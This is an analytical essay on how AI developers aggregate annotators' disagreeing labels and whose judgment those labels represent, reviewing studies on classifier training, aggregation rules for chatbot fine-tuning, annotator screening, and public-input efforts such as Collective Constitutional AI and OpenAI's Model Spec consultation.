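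The researchers then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged its predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
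| Accuracy on hateful or offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those disputes | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The results don't quite support Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusions that majority vote causes a problem later training can't repair, and that companies should change how they collect labels. Accuracy here means matching the majority label, so siding with the minority counts as an error. On a post with a 2–1 vote, one of the three annotators, picked at random, would match the majority only 67% of the time, and an accuracy of 58% is not far below that. Training on soft labels also left the accuracy gap between unanimous and disputed posts as wide as before, which suggests that training on majority labels didn't cause it.

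The training labels did affect confidence. A post that a classifier mislabels with 71% confidence is less likely to go to a human moderator than one it mislabels with 50% confidence. A company that uses people to check doubtful cases could therefore have a good reason to keep the individual votes, even if accuracy doesn't improve.

### Chatbots trained under five rules

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 AI responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. One question was how strongly the rater agreed, on a five-point scale, that the response was toxic.

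The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets, each with a different rule for resolving disagreement. They trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on these sets, using direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from before this training.

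| Rule | Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | All 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One per response, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | One per response, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater | One per response | −0.146 |
| Require full agreement | Only responses that all raters scored the same | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that suppressing minority views weakens training.

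The amount of data is another possible explanation. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as majority vote did. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of responses, so requiring full agreement would have left about 260 of the 1,761. That rule might have done much better with as much data as the other rules had.

Averaging and majority vote are fairer to compare because both start from the same responses and produce one rating for each. Averaging did much better, even though it also hides disagreement. This is probably because three people choosing from five options often give three different answers. If they choose 1, 2 and 4, the average rounds to 2, but majority vote picks one of the three at random. In such cases, majority vote works no better than keeping a single rater, which would explain why those two rules had such similar results. The experiment is therefore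 good evidence against majority vote on a five-point scale with three raters, but much weaker evidence that minority opinions made the chatbots safer.

Changing the raters affected toxicity less than changing the rule. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote was 0.084, though part of it may come from the extra data that keeping every rating provides.

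Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents people better. If a group finds blunt language harmless, a model that reflected its views more faithfully could score worse. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the researchers checked only 50 responses. They also started mostly from "uncensored" models, whose toxicity has more room to fall than a commercial chatbot's.

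Few other studies have tested how the choice of rule affects trained chatbots. Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they weighted annotators by estimated reliability, and NVIDIA compared its filtering rules only on reward models.

The least tested question is therefore how changed labels affect the behavior of a large chatbot trained with a reward model. To test this, a lab could apply several rules to the same votes, keep the number of training examples equal, and train a reward model and a chatbot on each resulting set of labels. It would then need to ask people on both sides of the original disagreements what they think of the chatbots' answers to contested prompts. A general benchmark could easily fail to show the difference, as the six-model ranking did.

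## Whose judgment the procedures follow

Judging how well a company handles disagreement requires knowing whose judgment it wants its labels to record. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a rapper calls his rivals in a well-known song, and the chatbot quotes the offensive word. The company's staff consider the answer acceptable, but 60 out of 100 annotators find it offensive. The company could conclude that the 60 misapplied its policy, that much of the public would take offense, or that the annotators have settled the question and the chatbot must stop quoting such words. These conclusions correspond to the three roles Coyne distinguishes, each of which calls for different procedures.

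### Three roles for the same annotators

In the simplest role, annotators are an extension of the designers, who have no time to judge every item themselves. The annotators try to answer as the designers would. On this view, the 60 made a mistake, and the company has no reason to hesitate before overruling them.

Annotators can also supply evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community thinks. As evidence of what a community thinks, the 60 votes give the company reason to believe that many people would be offended. The company may still let the chatbot quote the song, but ignoring this evidence would be irrational.

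If annotators have authority, their votes give the company a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to follow their decisions. The company would still design the process, but it could then leave the decisions to the group, as a government does after creating an independent agency.

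The table summarizes what each role implies.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their work | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgments | The designers' gold items, agreement rates | Usually one winning answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement rates | Usually one winning answer |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold items nor agreement rates | The share behind each answer |
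| Authority | A random or representative sample | Neither gold items nor agreement rates | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Majority rule is easier to accept when the same people vote on many questions, because those who lose one vote may win the next, but it is harder to defend to a group that loses every time.

The wording of the question also matters. Asking annotators which answer best fits company policy invites them to extend that policy to a new case. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive invites them to give evidence of what most people think, and asking whether the chatbot should be able to give that answer at all invites them to decide what it may say.

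### Why screening suits one role and defeats another

Suppose the 100 annotators reflect the public, so 60% object to quoting offensive words and 40% agree with the company. The company gives candidates a 50-question test, and a quarter of the questions concern this issue. Everyone shares the same standard on the other questions. Each candidate follows their own standard 80% of the time and makes mistakes the other 20%.

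Candidates who agree with the company will match its answers on 80% of the questions on average, and those who object will match on 65%. With a cutoff of 75%, which OpenAI used as a rough guide for InstructGPT, about 81% of those who agree would pass, but only 4% of those who object. About 93% of the people hired would then share the company's view, although most of the public rejects it.

This is a good result if the goal is to extend the company's judgment, because the company has found people who can reproduce that judgment and doesn't need the other candidates' opinions on song lyrics. A candidate who privately objects can still pass by predicting what the company would say, which is the skill the job requires.

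The same test is unsuitable if the company wants annotators to represent the public, because it selects mostly people who already agree with the company's policy. The panel would approve the chatbot's answer by a wide margin, and the company could present this as an independent group's endorsement of its policy. A larger panel chosen with the same test would have the same bias.

### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic said they were following

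Coyne treats InstructGPT as a clear case of extension, citing the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". That is a fair reading of their screening and instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that they were aligning the model to the annotators, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Those annotators' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them, and on the work being paid.

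OpenAI's customers also had influence, because they wrote most of the prompts. Their interests could differ from those of the people using their products, for example if a customer wanted users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The customers were also not representative of the public, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that would suit everyone.

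Anthropic's researchers took a different approach in the same year. In a passage on helpfulness and harmlessness that Coyne quotes, they wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Coyne classes this project under evidence, since the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But they also said, more modestly, that they wanted to test training techniques and didn't need to define the two words. The crowdworkers' influence seems to have been largely a side effect of leaving the words undefined.

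Most of the data also came from only about 20 workers. Even a random sample of 20 people is too small to measure public opinion well. If half the public held a certain view, the share in the sample would be off by at least 10 percentage points about half the time. Anthropic's workers weren't a random sample, since they were prolific and the researchers kept those who wrote well. Their labels may be decent evidence of whether an answer is clear or correct, but they are weak evidence of what Americans consider harmful.

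### Do the labs mix incompatible roles?

Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because authority depends on annotators' independence from the designers. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't follow two different standards at once. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict deserves respect both because jurors are randomly chosen and because they tend to get the facts right.

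Coyne finds "minor cases" of conflict at both labs. OpenAI screened for agreement with its researchers but also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which suggests it wanted independent knowledge. This may be consistent, because Coyne allows an exception where the designers want to track other people's judgments, and OpenAI wanted annotators sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

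The scoring of the test is harder to defend, because OpenAI's researchers had labeled the sensitive passages themselves. A candidate who recognized a slur the researchers had missed would lose marks for it. A company that hires people for knowledge it lacks should at least check why candidates disagree with its labels before rejecting them.

Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with crowdworkers in a Slack channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' independent judgment, though perhaps unavoidably. How serious this is depends on what the researchers said. Pointing out a broken link doesn't affect a worker's values, but telling them which of two answers is more harmful replaces their judgment with the researcher's.

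Another criticism is that the instructions are vague. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that instructions like this may partly explain low agreement. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this idea, since annotators agreed far more often when they had detailed criteria. But uncertainty about whose standard to apply can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers on OpenAI's summarization project knew whose standard they were applying and still disagreed with each other about as often as their annotators did.

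The most serious problem that Coyne describes is "misattribution", where a company publicly credits experts or the public with decisions that it controlled, which makes the company seem less responsible for any harm. Neither paper from 2022 is a good example of this. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged their own influence, and Anthropic's did not present their crowdworkers as representatives of anyone. On this evidence, the labs' procedures were somewhat muddled but not deceptive.

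### What Google's statement would mean for raters

A company can also collect people's judgments without training on them. Google told the Guardian, in the article reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, that ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

Taken at face value, this means that Google's raters only supply evidence, and no reward model learns from their choices. The word "directly" does not rule out that raters could still have considerable influence as a group. If Google tested two versions of Gemini and released the one with higher ratings, a shared preference among raters for long answers would affect what millions of users see, even though no rating had entered the training data.

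Individual raters would have very little influence on an average. If Google averages 10,000 ratings, one rater who flags a dangerous answer about chemotherapy can lower the share of acceptable answers by only 0.01 percentage points. In training, the same label could matter more, because it might be one of only a few about chemotherapy. Under the arrangement Google describes, the rater's warning has an effect only if someone reads it separately from the average.

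Some raters told the Guardian about work that went beyond rating. Rachael Sawyer flagged violent and sexually explicit material for removal, and Rebecca Jackson-Artis said she entered information into the model. Google's statement doesn't clearly cover either task. The raters couldn't clarify this, since one said they had "no idea where it was going".

If the statement is true and raters don't shape Google's models, the company can hardly blame raters when a model gives bad advice.

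### The case for company control and the case for a wider say

Company control makes it easier to apply one standard everywhere. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that explicit rules make responses to similar requests more consistent and help people tell whether a behavior is intended or a fault. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version.

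Company control also makes it clearer who is responsible. When annotators decide, the company can say that it had good reason not to interfere, and it may become hard to hold anyone accountable for harm. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak. Outsiders have little claim to decide whether a company's chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

A company may also understand risks that nobody can see in a single response. An annotator might reasonably consider one persuasive political message harmless, but the company has to think about a customer who generates a million of them, each tailored to a different voter.

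But specialist knowledge mostly helps a company predict what a rule will do. It doesn't settle how much offense to accept in exchange for more freedom. OpenAI acknowledges that many questions about model behavior have no moral answer everyone can agree on. Its staff have no special expertise on those questions, and the company has its own interests. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's license to operate.

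The argument for giving more people a say is strongest here, because chatbots affect people who had no part in designing them, and the people they harm are often well placed to recognize the harm. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes AI values as "primarily set by a small number of AI developers". But wider participation also has difficulties. Someone must decide which public to ask, a majority can override a minority, and participants may not foresee the consequences of a rule.

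Coyne would have different groups settle different questions. The company could decide on tone, knowledgeable annotators could check medication doses, and a survey could establish whether people find quoted song lyrics offensive. A representative panel could have the final say on whether a chatbot should answer politically controversial questions. This seems sensible, and NVIDIA already collects separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. But Coyne doesn't say who should decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

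### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles instead. The project, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI model compares responses by applying a written list of principles (the "constitution"). It had five main steps:

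1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules for a chatbot. After 30 votes, they could add rules of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, which left 275 statements.
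4. They selected the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to an AI model.
5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

To measure breadth of support, software sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups, so the score for each statement was

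group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

If group 1 contains 80% of participants, a statement supported by 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 has 86% support overall but scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50). A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86). The cutoff was about 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. To pass, a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group, however small the group.

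This protects a minority much better than majority vote does, provided the software recognizes it as a group. But statements that divide the two groups drop out, so the constitution gives little guidance on the questions people disagree about most. The researchers also chose the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and not by considering how much agreement a rule ought to have.

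About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and did about as well in mathematics and language understanding. Raters hired through Surge AI found the two models about equally helpful but slightly favored the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

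The model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. So if a company treats people's political views as evidence of what its chatbot should say, it will build a different chatbot than if it lets people decide how the chatbot should behave.

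In Coyne's terms, the project came closer than ordinary annotation to giving the public authority. Participants were roughly representative, though the researchers could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools. But the researchers trained the model for an experiment, and their method did not require Anthropic to use the same constitution for its commercial models.

### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

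OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Model Spec directly.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which OpenAI took as broad support for its rules. But the company acknowledged that the model may have agreed with people partly because OpenAI had previously trained it with data related to human preferences. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses again without the Model Spec and seeing how far agreement falls.

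Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks such as mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. According to a summary by LLMBase, the proposals OpenAI held back concerned tailored political content and erotica.

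OpenAI therefore treated participants' views as evidence and kept the authority to decide. The company is open about this, so it isn't misattributing the decisions, although "collective alignment" may suggest more power than participants had. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Users and developers can't override the highest rules, so the public has the least say over the rules that individuals can't change for themselves. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

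To give participants authority in Coyne's sense, OpenAI would have to announce in advance which questions a representative panel would decide, and then follow the panel's answers. It has some reason to be cautious, because participants in this exercise judged individual responses and were not asked to weigh one principle against another.

Hitzig and colleagues later released full and short versions of a set of criteria that the same participants had written or rated. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of them contradictory. The short version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it,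 while under another it should include relevant Islamic context. The short version includes neither criterion, so a developer who used only that version wouldn't know that participants disagreed about the role of religion.
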